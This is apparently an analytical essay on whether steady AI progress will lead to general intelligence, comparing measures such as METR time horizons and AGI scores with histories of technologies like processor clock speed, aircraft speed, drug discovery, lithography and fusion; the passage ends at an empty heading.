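A more general objection to every measure of AI progress is that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Without one, you can't say that progress is steady or speeding up. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. Chess ratings form one for the odds of winning. Places in a race don't, because the winner may have finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up.

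Percentages on a test don't provide it, because the last ten points may be far harder than the first ten, or only more badly worded. The ECI looks more promising, since it puts many tests on one scale. In simplified form, its model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* equal to 1, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88 to 95 percent. The two steps are equal because the formula makes them equal. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps between models, while leaving their order almost untouched.

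The time horizon has a real unit, hours of human work, but this is not a unit of capability. The step from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours added more hours than all earlier AI research had, but only about 1.2 doublings. We can't tell from the data which description of the gain is right. Pretraining loss has the same problem, since nobody knows whether equal drops in loss bring equal gains in capability.

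Test makers also distort the trend by designing new tests to separate current models and dropping tests that every model passes. A steady rise may therefore partly reflect how quickly people write harder tests.

None of this undermines rankings. If a new model beats its predecessor on nearly every test, it is very probably better, whatever the units. That is enough to show that progress hasn't stopped, but not whether it is speeding up or how far it has to go. Rescaling also preserves Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, because tasks that are equally hard on one scale are equally hard on any rescaled version of it.

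Judging whether an AI has general intelligence means checking whether it does at least as well as skilled people on each kind of task. That only requires ranking their performance, so it doesn't need an interval scale either. Forecasting when AI will match skilled people on every kind of task does require a quantity to extrapolate. METR's measure of task length in hours can be used for forecasts about task length, such as when AI will complete month-long software projects. Using it to forecast general intelligence also requires showing that AI's other abilities keep up.

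### Checkable and open-ended work

The best evidence that AI's abilities don't all keep pace with the rising measures comes from tasks that a program can't grade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One cause is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when a program can't score the attempts.

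METR's update included some open-ended work. Besides designing evaluations, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. But they are improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

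Results on real work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents do the company's research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

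Engineers can test inference code, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. Context probably also matters. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can start at once, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on a project for a year knows much that no instructions mention. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

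In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80 percent reliability on benchmarks and in companies' internal work. For 1 September, he gives a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models. OpenAI's figure for its internal work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. For matched models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmarks predict.

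The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from ECI scores, and it is about as long as the best horizon METR measured in November at only 50 percent reliability, so a measured 80 percent horizon would be shorter. The internal figures may also be too low if some of the tasks were impossible as set, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks were impossible, no system could have an 80 percent horizon. A large gap would remain after a generous correction, but its size is very uncertain.

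The gap would matter less if every kind of work were improving at a similar rate from a different starting point. METR found roughly this pattern in other domains, with similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the usual reading of the chart, and its author has since argued that the other domains don't provide independent confirmation, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the trends are as general as they look, but it isn't evidence that open-ended abilities have stopped improving. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that they are still improving.

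People most often name three abilities that the measures might leave out. The first is producing something new. AI's recent results in mathematics, which changed Patel's forecast, show that models can make discoveries when a proof can be checked. It is less clear whether they can decide which discoveries to pursue. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

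Continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, is a clearer weakness. METR's comparison with a new hire makes the models look better than they are in one respect, because a new hire soon learns the job. Patel's complaint that current models lack basic learning capabilities is about this difference, which a test made of separate, self-contained tasks can hardly detect.

None of the three main measures tests physical skill. The definition of general intelligence used here covers only cognitive tasks, so an AI could meet it without being able to control a robot well. If the definition included the work of a cook or an electrician, even a perfect record on METR's tasks would be little evidence of general intelligence.

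### Scoring general intelligence directly

Researchers can design a new measure whose top score is defined as general intelligence, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a lower standard than matching skilled people at their own work. Their measure covers ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used model of human cognition. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent is AGI.

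On the test of general intelligence proposed in "A Definition of AGI", GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics, reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The paper warns that a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can hide this weakness without fixing it.

This scale satisfies the third premise by definition, because general intelligence has a finite value on it. Extrapolating the total is still risky. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029, but both models scored zero for memory storage, so the same method predicts no progress there. A model with full marks for everything else would score 90 percent and still forget each day's work. The forecast depends on whether developers solve that problem,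 which can't be inferred from the other nine scores.

The equal weights are also a choice. Giving memory 30 percent instead of 10 would lower every total, and no experiment could show which weighting is correct. The separate scores are more informative than their sum.

### Who says that general intelligence has arrived

Some researchers think AI has already reached general intelligence, usually because they set a lower threshold for it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the models of that year were general in the sense that matters, since they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including ones their developers had not planned for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1940s machine that was the first general-purpose electronic computer despite being far worse than its successors. By this definition,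 a system that can handle a wide range of tasks is general even if it does many of them badly.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a stronger claim in *Nature* in early 2026. They argued that current language models have human-level general intelligence, because we call people intelligent even though no one is an expert at everything. That is a fair point, but it concerns a different standard, since a system could be as broadly capable as an ordinary person and still be worse than an accountant at accounting or an editor at editing.

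*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a scheme from Google DeepMind, accommodates both views by grading performance and breadth separately. It placed ChatGPT at the first level, "emerging" AGI, which requires only that a system match or somewhat exceed an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. The next level, "competent", requires at least the median performance of skilled adults.

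OpenAI's Sam Altman went further in one sense, saying on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The word usually refers to runaway technological change, so his remark is about the pace of progress, not about whether any system has met a definition of AGI. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects even that claim about pace.

OpenAI's formal announcements are more limited. In September it said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If general intelligence means matching skilled humans, it would include doing a researcher's job, so the company's schedule puts it in the future.

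## Which technologies improved for decades and then stopped short?

A schedule such as OpenAI's can fail even when it is based on decades of steady progress, as forecasts of processor clock speeds and supersonic travel did. Drug research became less productive while its tools improved, and centuries of advances in chemistry never turned lead into gold. All four are hand-picked failures, so they show how progress can fall short but not how often it does.

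### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of times its internal clock ticks per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. A faster clock speeds up almost any program without extra work by the programmer. Gelsinger (2001), then Intel's architecture chief, wrote in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade. He attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to better designs. According to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), almost any software doubled in speed every 18 to 20 months through the 1980s and 1990s.

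The gains came cheaply because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge the transistor has to move per volt. Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 of its old value. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, and so does the transistor's area. As *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) explains, chipmakers could therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and power budget with each generation.

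Dennard scaling broke down because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on, and lowering that minimum lets more current leak through while the transistor is off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1) but halves its area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to around 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock speed at about 4 GHz.

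Intel's engineers foresaw the problem. In February 2001, Gelsinger told a conference of chip designers that if the trends of the past 30 years continued, processors would soon need far too much power to be practical. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports his prediction that, on that path, chips would match a nuclear reactor for heat by 2010 and the sun's surface five years later. He also named one of the eventual remedies, putting several processors on one chip.

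Yet the same conference paper ends with the prediction that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010. Gelsinger had reasons for optimism. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data to forecast a speed of just over 0.25 GHz for the year 2000, and its chips had since reached 1 GHz. Clock speeds had also flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, and risen again when the industry switched to a different kind of transistor circuit. Outsiders reasoned similarly. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* forecast 8 to 10 GHz within five years, since Intel's previous design looked set to end up almost nine times as fast as it began.

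Processor clock speeds began to flatten in early 2003, according to *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004). Intel's fastest chips had reached 3.4 GHz by the end of 2004, but the earlier trend would have taken them to 10 GHz within months. Intel postponed its 4 GHz chip in mid-2004 and cancelled it that autumn. Clock speeds then rose slowly. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) gives 3 GHz for 2008 and 5 to 6 GHz for 2022, which is about one doubling in 14 years, compared with seven at the pace of the 1990s.

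Each generation of chips still had more transistors, and chipmakers used them to add processors, or cores. Gelsinger had explained that doubling the area of a single processor made it only about 1.4 times as fast, while two processors in the same area could do nearly twice as much if the work could be divided between them. But much of the work could not be divided. Sutter warned that two 3 GHz cores were less useful than one at 6 GHz and that most existing programs would gain almost nothing from the extra cores. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) concludes that multicore chips could not match the old pace of doubling performance every 18 to 24 months.

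Neural networks benefited from the change because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplications that can run in parallel, and graphics processors have thousands of small cores for doing that. A forecaster in 2001 who extrapolated clock speed, as Gelsinger did, would have been wrong by a factor of roughly five to ten by 2010. A forecast that total computing power would grow would have been right, but for the wrong reason, and only for work that can be split into parts.

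### Aircraft speed

In 1905 the Wright brothers' third aeroplane flew at about 61 km/h. On 28 July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, reached 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for a crewed jet aircraft. Speed had increased 58-fold in 71 years, doubling about every 12 years. If it had kept increasing at that rate, the record would now be around 60,000 km/h, more than enough to escape the Earth's gravity.

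Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the history of aircraft speed as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its fundamental limits and gave way to a better one. The clearest example is the propeller, which loses efficiency as its blade tips approach the speed of sound. The 1939 speed record for piston-engined propeller aircraft stood until 1969, when a pilot beat it by only about 3 percent. By then jets had passed 3,300 km/h, so aircraft speed overall had kept rising rapidly even though propellers had plateaued.

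The last engine type reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and Astral Codex Ten says there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. (It calls these engines ramjets, but the Blackbird's were turbojets that sent part of their air around the engine's core at high speed.) Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, had reached about 7,270 km/h with a pilot aboard in 1967. But a rocket has to carry its own oxygen as well as its fuel, which makes it a poor way to cross an ocean. The Blackbird was expensive to fly, satellites could do much of its work, and the Air Force retired it for good in 1998.

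Passenger jets stopped getting faster much earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about the same speed as airliners do today. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, flew more than twice as fast and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. It crossed from London to New York in about three and a half hours. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Since 2003, the fastest scheduled Atlantic crossing has taken about twice as long.

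Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the engine's limit and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type, but this is easier to say in hindsight. In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 so that airlines could convert it into a freighter. Boeing knew a great deal about what aircraft could do but misjudged the airlines, which wanted cheaper seats more than faster flights. Manufacturers went on improving fuel efficiency for decades after they had stopped improving speed.

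So a technology can stop well short of any physical limit if the next step costs more than buyers think it is worth. Harris's second assumption is that people will keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable. This is a stronger argument for AI than it would have been for aircraft, since general intelligence would be useful in nearly every job and Concorde saved a few travellers a few hours. But however valuable general intelligence would be, the next improvement has to be worth its own cost, and investors have to believe that in advance.

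### Drug discovery

Drug research tools improved enormously, but the results per dollar got worse. The usual measure is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves per billion dollars of research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that this number fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, computer-aided design and automated chemical screening improved by orders of magnitude. Scannell and three colleagues named the decline Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

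The industry kept producing drugs, but each one cost more. Approvals stayed between about 20 and 30 a year until 2010 and have roughly doubled since. Because spending grew while approvals were stable, the decline appears only in approvals per dollar spent.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes:

- Every new drug has to beat the existing ones, most of which are now cheap generics. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new band would struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' records for almost nothing.
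- Regulators have demanded more evidence of safety since the thalidomide disaster, and they rarely relax a requirement.
- Companies responded to problems by adding people and money.
- Researchers overestimated how much faster laboratory methods would improve a drug's chances of working in patients.

The last of these has since become the centre of Scannell's account. Before a drug reaches patients, researchers try it in cells, animals or computer simulations, and the value of those tests depends on how well they predict what will happen in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley measure this by the correlation between test results and results in people. Raising that correlation by 0.1 can do as much good as screening a hundred times as many chemicals. Good tests also become less useful once they have led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections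 and high blood pressure were reliable, so companies found drugs that worked. After the patents expired, there was little money to be made from new drugs for those diseases, and research moved on to conditions such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor.

A more familiar explanation is that the industry has already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define the fruit and forget how difficult the old discoveries were. The argument is also circular if its only evidence is that research has become less productive. Scannell and Bosley recognise that their own explanation may be partly a version of it, with reliable tests as the fruit.

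People in the field noticed the trend early, asking in a 1980 *Nature* article what was slowing drug innovation and speculating in another article in 1982 about an end to the search for new drugs. The decline continued for almost another 30 years, partly because companies could afford it. Profits grew along with research costs, and financial returns began to fall only around 2000.

It is unclear whether the industry has recovered since 2010. Scannell's essay describes a modest improvement, due partly to a shift towards drugs for rare diseases, which fewer patients can use. He later told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and concludes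 that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive". Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* gives an expected return on research of 7.0 percent for 2025, up from 4.3 percent two years earlier, but its *Navigating the GLP boom* finds that the 2025 figure drops to 2.9 percent without one group of obesity and diabetes drugs.

Meanwhile, the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). It then fell slightly, though the fall may be partly an artefact of how the data were collected. Candidates therefore increased about fourfold while approvals increased about twofold. Scannell thinks AI will help where researchers already have good biological data, but that otherwise it only produces wrong answers faster.

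### Research effort behind a steady trend

Drug research is an extreme case of something more common. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and companies. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in every area it covers. Its best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping up the usual doubling of transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

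Whether this means that ideas are getting harder to find depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, questions the use of a constant percentage as the benchmark. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number added about 2,300, while doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds a billion. Measured in transistors added, each researcher today achieves far more than a researcher in 1971, even with the gain divided among 18 times as many researchers.

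On either scale, the doublings continued only because companies kept hiring. Progress can continue while the return on research falls, as it did for half a century under Moore's law, but as in the tenfold series, the inputs have to keep multiplying.

### Lead into gold

European alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. Lead was cheap and, like gold, heavy, so the idea seemed reasonable. They got much better at handling matter. They learned to distil liquids and make strong acids, and in 1669 the German alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while looking for gold in urine. Some of the best scientists of the time thought success was possible. Isaac Newton worked on alchemy for decades, and in 1689 Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, helped repeal an English law against making gold.

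Alchemists could not have turned lead into gold by improving their methods, because chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around an atom's nucleus. The number of protons in the nucleus determines the element, and gold has 79 while lead has 82. A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while removing a proton takes several million. Nobody knew this until the early twentieth century, when physicists discovered the nucleus and found that one element could change into another.

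Physicists have now turned lead into gold, as the alchemists wanted to, but in amounts too small to make anyone rich. At the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, lead nuclei pass so close to each other at almost the speed of light that their electromagnetic fields can knock three protons out of a nucleus. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that this produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. Gibney (2025) reports that an older CERN accelerator had already turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004. The new gold is radioactive, as Jowett (2025) explains in *Alchemy by pure light*, and it flies into the wall of the beam pipe, where it breaks apart almost at once.

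Alchemy is the closest historical match to Dreyfus's man in the tree. Alchemists made real progress, some of which passed into chemistry, but none of it brought them closer to making gold. Today's AI is in a better position in that it already does many of the tasks that general intelligence requires, whereas the alchemists never made any gold. The comparison fits individual abilities better than AI as a whole. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

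### Sorting the causes

Most of these technologies stopped short for more than one reason. Heat limited the Blackbird's engines before budgets limited their successors, and drug companies faced stricter regulation as well as harder problems. Still, each case has a main cause, and each main cause shows a weakness in a different premise of the argument that steady AI progress will eventually lead to general intelligence.

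The first premise can be true but misleading, because a record of steady results leaves out the resources needed to produce them. The second assumes that the mechanism behind a trend will keep working. Dennard scaling, for example, worked until voltages stopped falling. The third assumes that the method is of the right kind, and the fourth that someone will keep funding it.

| Main cause | Case | Premise that overlooks it | Was the goal met another way? |
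|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of ideas | Drug discovery | 1. Progress has been steady on some measure | Partly: approvals have doubled since 2010, at a very high cost per drug |
| Physical limit | Clock speed | 2. The improvement will continue | Yes, for work that can run in parallel |
| Wrong method | Lead into gold | 3. The goal lies on the same scale | Yes, by nuclear physics, in useless amounts |
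| Economics | Aircraft speed | 4. Nothing stops the process first | Rockets fly faster, but no airliner in service matches Concorde |

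## How often were stalls and predicted limits only temporary?

Many stalls have ended, and engineers have often passed limits that experts had confidently predicted. But no study covered here has measured what share of stalls are temporary, so we have no historical percentage to apply to AI. The evidence is some well-documented cases and a few larger samples, and the samples suggest that flat years are a normal part of progress.

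### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with optical lithography, which shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Smaller patterns make faster chips, so the industry wants to know how small the patterns can get. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. She found that experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, yet it still dominated the industry in 1994.

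The experts had good physics behind them. The smallest feature a machine can print is

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and *k* depends on the coating and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s, experts thought the shortest usable wavelength was about 0.24 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and took *k* to be 1. They also thought that larger lenses would not help, because a larger lens has a shallower depth of focus:

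depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the smallest feature. That requirement caps the numerical aperture at 0.5/3, or about 0.167, and the smallest feature is then 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 microns.

The formulas were correct, but all the numbers except the wavelength soon changed. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and made much larger lenses. Chipmakers learned to control focus so well that they needed a depth of focus only about equal to the size of the smallest feature. Better coatings and process control lowered *k* to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table applies the same formula to each set of assumptions, and the last row adds the lenses and lasers that came later.

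| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | Numerical aperture | *k* | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Larger lenses and laboratory *k* | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Modern deep-ultraviolet light, with water under the lens | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.036 |

When Henderson was writing, experts had moved the predicted limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. Resor, writing in the trade press, describes a later roadmap in which optical lithography would be replaced before features reached 0.10 microns, and says this plan didn't last long either. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which the trade blog SemiWiki blames mostly on the false belief that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns.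 Pease also blames a focus on resolution. Electron beams and X-rays could print finer lines, but he argues that a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one.

Chipmakers did eventually need something else, and around 2019 they began mass-producing the finest layers of their chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 0.0135 microns. A limit did exist, but it was about 40 times further away than first forecast and took four decades to matter.

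Henderson also points out that the forecast could easily have looked right. If X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, nobody would have built the better lenses that disproved it, and historians would have explained that optical lithography had reached its physical limit.

### One supposed limit at several levels

In a 1992 article, Clayton Christensen used the specifications of disk drives sold in the 1970s and 1980s to compare how densely different firms could store data. Many engineers believed that the standard recording heads, made of a magnetic ceramic called ferrite, were close to their limit and that firms would have to switch to thin-film heads. IBM switched early. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving ferrite heads and reached considerably higher densities with them before switching.

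If ferrite had a fixed limit, the firms should have reached it at about the same density. Christensen concluded that a firm's forecast of a limit could be self-fulfilling, because engineers who expect a method to level off move their effort to its successor. The old method then stops improving, even if it could have improved further. He studied only one industry, but he could compare firms facing the same physics, which isn't possible in a history of a single technology.

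### Solar power

Official forecasts repeatedly showed solar power's growth leveling off. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a figure the world passed in 2016. The projection implied adding about 11 gigawatts a year, but the world added about 17 in 2010 and roughly 600 in 2024. Later forecasts started from the higher level of annual installations but often showed it staying nearly flat.

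The agency presented these figures as scenarios of what existing policies would produce. That fairly defends any single outlook, but a planner who used them as forecasts would have made the same mistake year after year. Governments kept adding policies, partly because solar panels kept getting cheaper.

The price of solar modules stalled once, in the mid-2000s, when a shortage of purified silicon kept it roughly level for several years. The stall was temporary, and prices fell sharply after new silicon plants opened.

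*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used solar modules to demonstrate a forecasting method. Module prices fell about 2,330-fold in real terms between 1956 and 2013, when they were 82 cents per watt. From 1980 onward, they fell about 10 percent a year. The paper gave only a 5 percent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Extending its trend gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, but wholesale prices had already fallen to roughly that level by 2024. This simple extrapolation was pessimistic, though much less so than the official outlooks.

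### Record life expectancy

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, reported that life expectancy in the country where people live longest had risen steadily for 160 years, by three months per year. Experts repeatedly said it was close to a limit, but it passed the limits they proposed. In 1928, for example, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum of 64.75 years, unaware that women's life expectancy in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

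Life expectancy leveled off in some countries, but Oeppen and Vaupel attribute this to laggards catching up and leaders falling behind. The record kept rising because another country took the lead whenever the leader slowed. A forecaster who followed only the country leading at the time would have seen a plateau that was absent from the wider trend.

The newest data fit their line less well. Japanese women held the record in 2000, with a life expectancy of about 84.6 years. Rising by a quarter of a year per year, the record would have reached about 89.6 by 2020 and 90.6 by 2024. Life expectancy for Japanese women was 87.7 in 2020 and 87.1 in 2024. The pandemic explains part of the later gap, but they were already almost two years below the line in 2020.

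Two recent studies found a broader slowdown. In *Nature Aging* in 2024, Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed since 1990. Olshansky had proposed in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85. Japan has passed that figure for women, but not for its population overall. In *PNAS* in 2025, José Andrade and colleagues forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. They found life expectancy is rising 37 to 52 percent more slowly from one birth year to the next than it did for people born earlier in the twentieth century.

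Andrade and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown in life expectancy to the earlier fall in infant deaths. That fall added many years for past generations, but so few infants now die in rich countries that reducing the number further can add little. Future gains have to come mostly from preventing deaths in old age, which adds fewer years per life saved. A new treatment for ageing could restart the trend. The failure of earlier predicted limits is a reason to distrust exact maximums, but not to expect the old pace to continue when its main source has nearly run out.

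### Fusion energy

Fusion reactors are designed to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Researchers often track progress by the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel times its temperature times how long it retains its heat. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best value doubled roughly every 1.8 years. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, about two thirds of the power used to heat the fuel.

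Progress then paused. The main international plan was to build ITER, a much larger and more expensive reactor in France. The partners first aimed to start it in 2016, but their 2024 plan moved the start of research to 2034.

Fusion experiments set new records on other measures. JET released about 22 megajoules of fusion energy in a single experiment in 1997, 59 in 2021 and 69 in 2023. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, which compresses fuel with lasers, became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the target. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the reaction released 3.15. By 2025 the facility had reached 8.6 megajoules.

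Whether the stall is over depends on the measure. JET's later experiments lasted longer but did not beat its 1997 peak power, and by 2025 no magnetic machine had beaten the triple product that Japan's JT-60U reached in the 1990s. The National Ignition Facility draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so it is still far from generating electricity. If ITER or one of its private competitors works as planned, people will describe the 2000s as a delay in building the next machine. Fusion will count as a case that fell short if none of them leads to an affordable power plant.

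### Long waits between improvements

Anyone can choose cases that support either conclusion, so samples of many technologies are better evidence. In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis traced 14 technologies from four markets to test whether technologies follow a single S-curve. They mostly found long stretches of little improvement broken by jumps. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind a rival, arc-discharge lighting, before a large improvement put it back in front. An S-curve fitted at any time during those two decades would have matched the record well but failed to predict that improvement.

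In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies and 804 years of combined data. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on the market, such as the light output per watt of a light bulb. They estimated the typical time between improvements in each technology and how large those improvements were.

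The average wait ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, and the median across technologies was about 4.5 years. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from these averages. It assumes improvements arrive at random times, a simpler model than the one Sood and colleagues used.

| Technology | Average wait (years) | Average gain per improvement | Waits longer than five years, if timing is random |
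|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulb | 19.7 | 12% | 78% |
| Gas-discharge lamp | 14.0 | 31% | 70% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 | 260% | 63% |
| LED lamp | 3.6 | 40% | 25% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.25 | 42% | 2% |

Whether a stall is unusually long depends on the technology's usual pace of improvement. Five years without improvement would be ordinary for gas-discharge lamps but a strong warning sign for magnetic storage.

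Sood and colleagues also tested forecasts of the last five years of each series. A forecast of no change had a smaller median error than the exponential curve and all three kinds of S-curve, because many technologies stood still for much of a five-year period. Their own model, which predicts separate steps and waits, did better still. A no-change forecast would become worse over several decades, but its success here suggests that smooth curves can be unreliable over short periods.

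In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used a much larger collection of about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They studied 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the level that only the best 1 percent of products reached. They counted an advance whenever that level improved by more than about 26 percent between observations. Of the bursts of progress they found, 77.8 percent lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain.

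Their threshold explains some of this pattern. A component that improved by a steady 20 percent a year would never count as an advance, and each window had to start with a large gain. The results show that large improvements in electronics tend to come alone, but they don't show that most progress comes that way. Large improvements were also hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong extended the work to 204 capabilities, adding information about products and competing manufacturers did not improve their forecasts.

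### Forecast errors and fading trends

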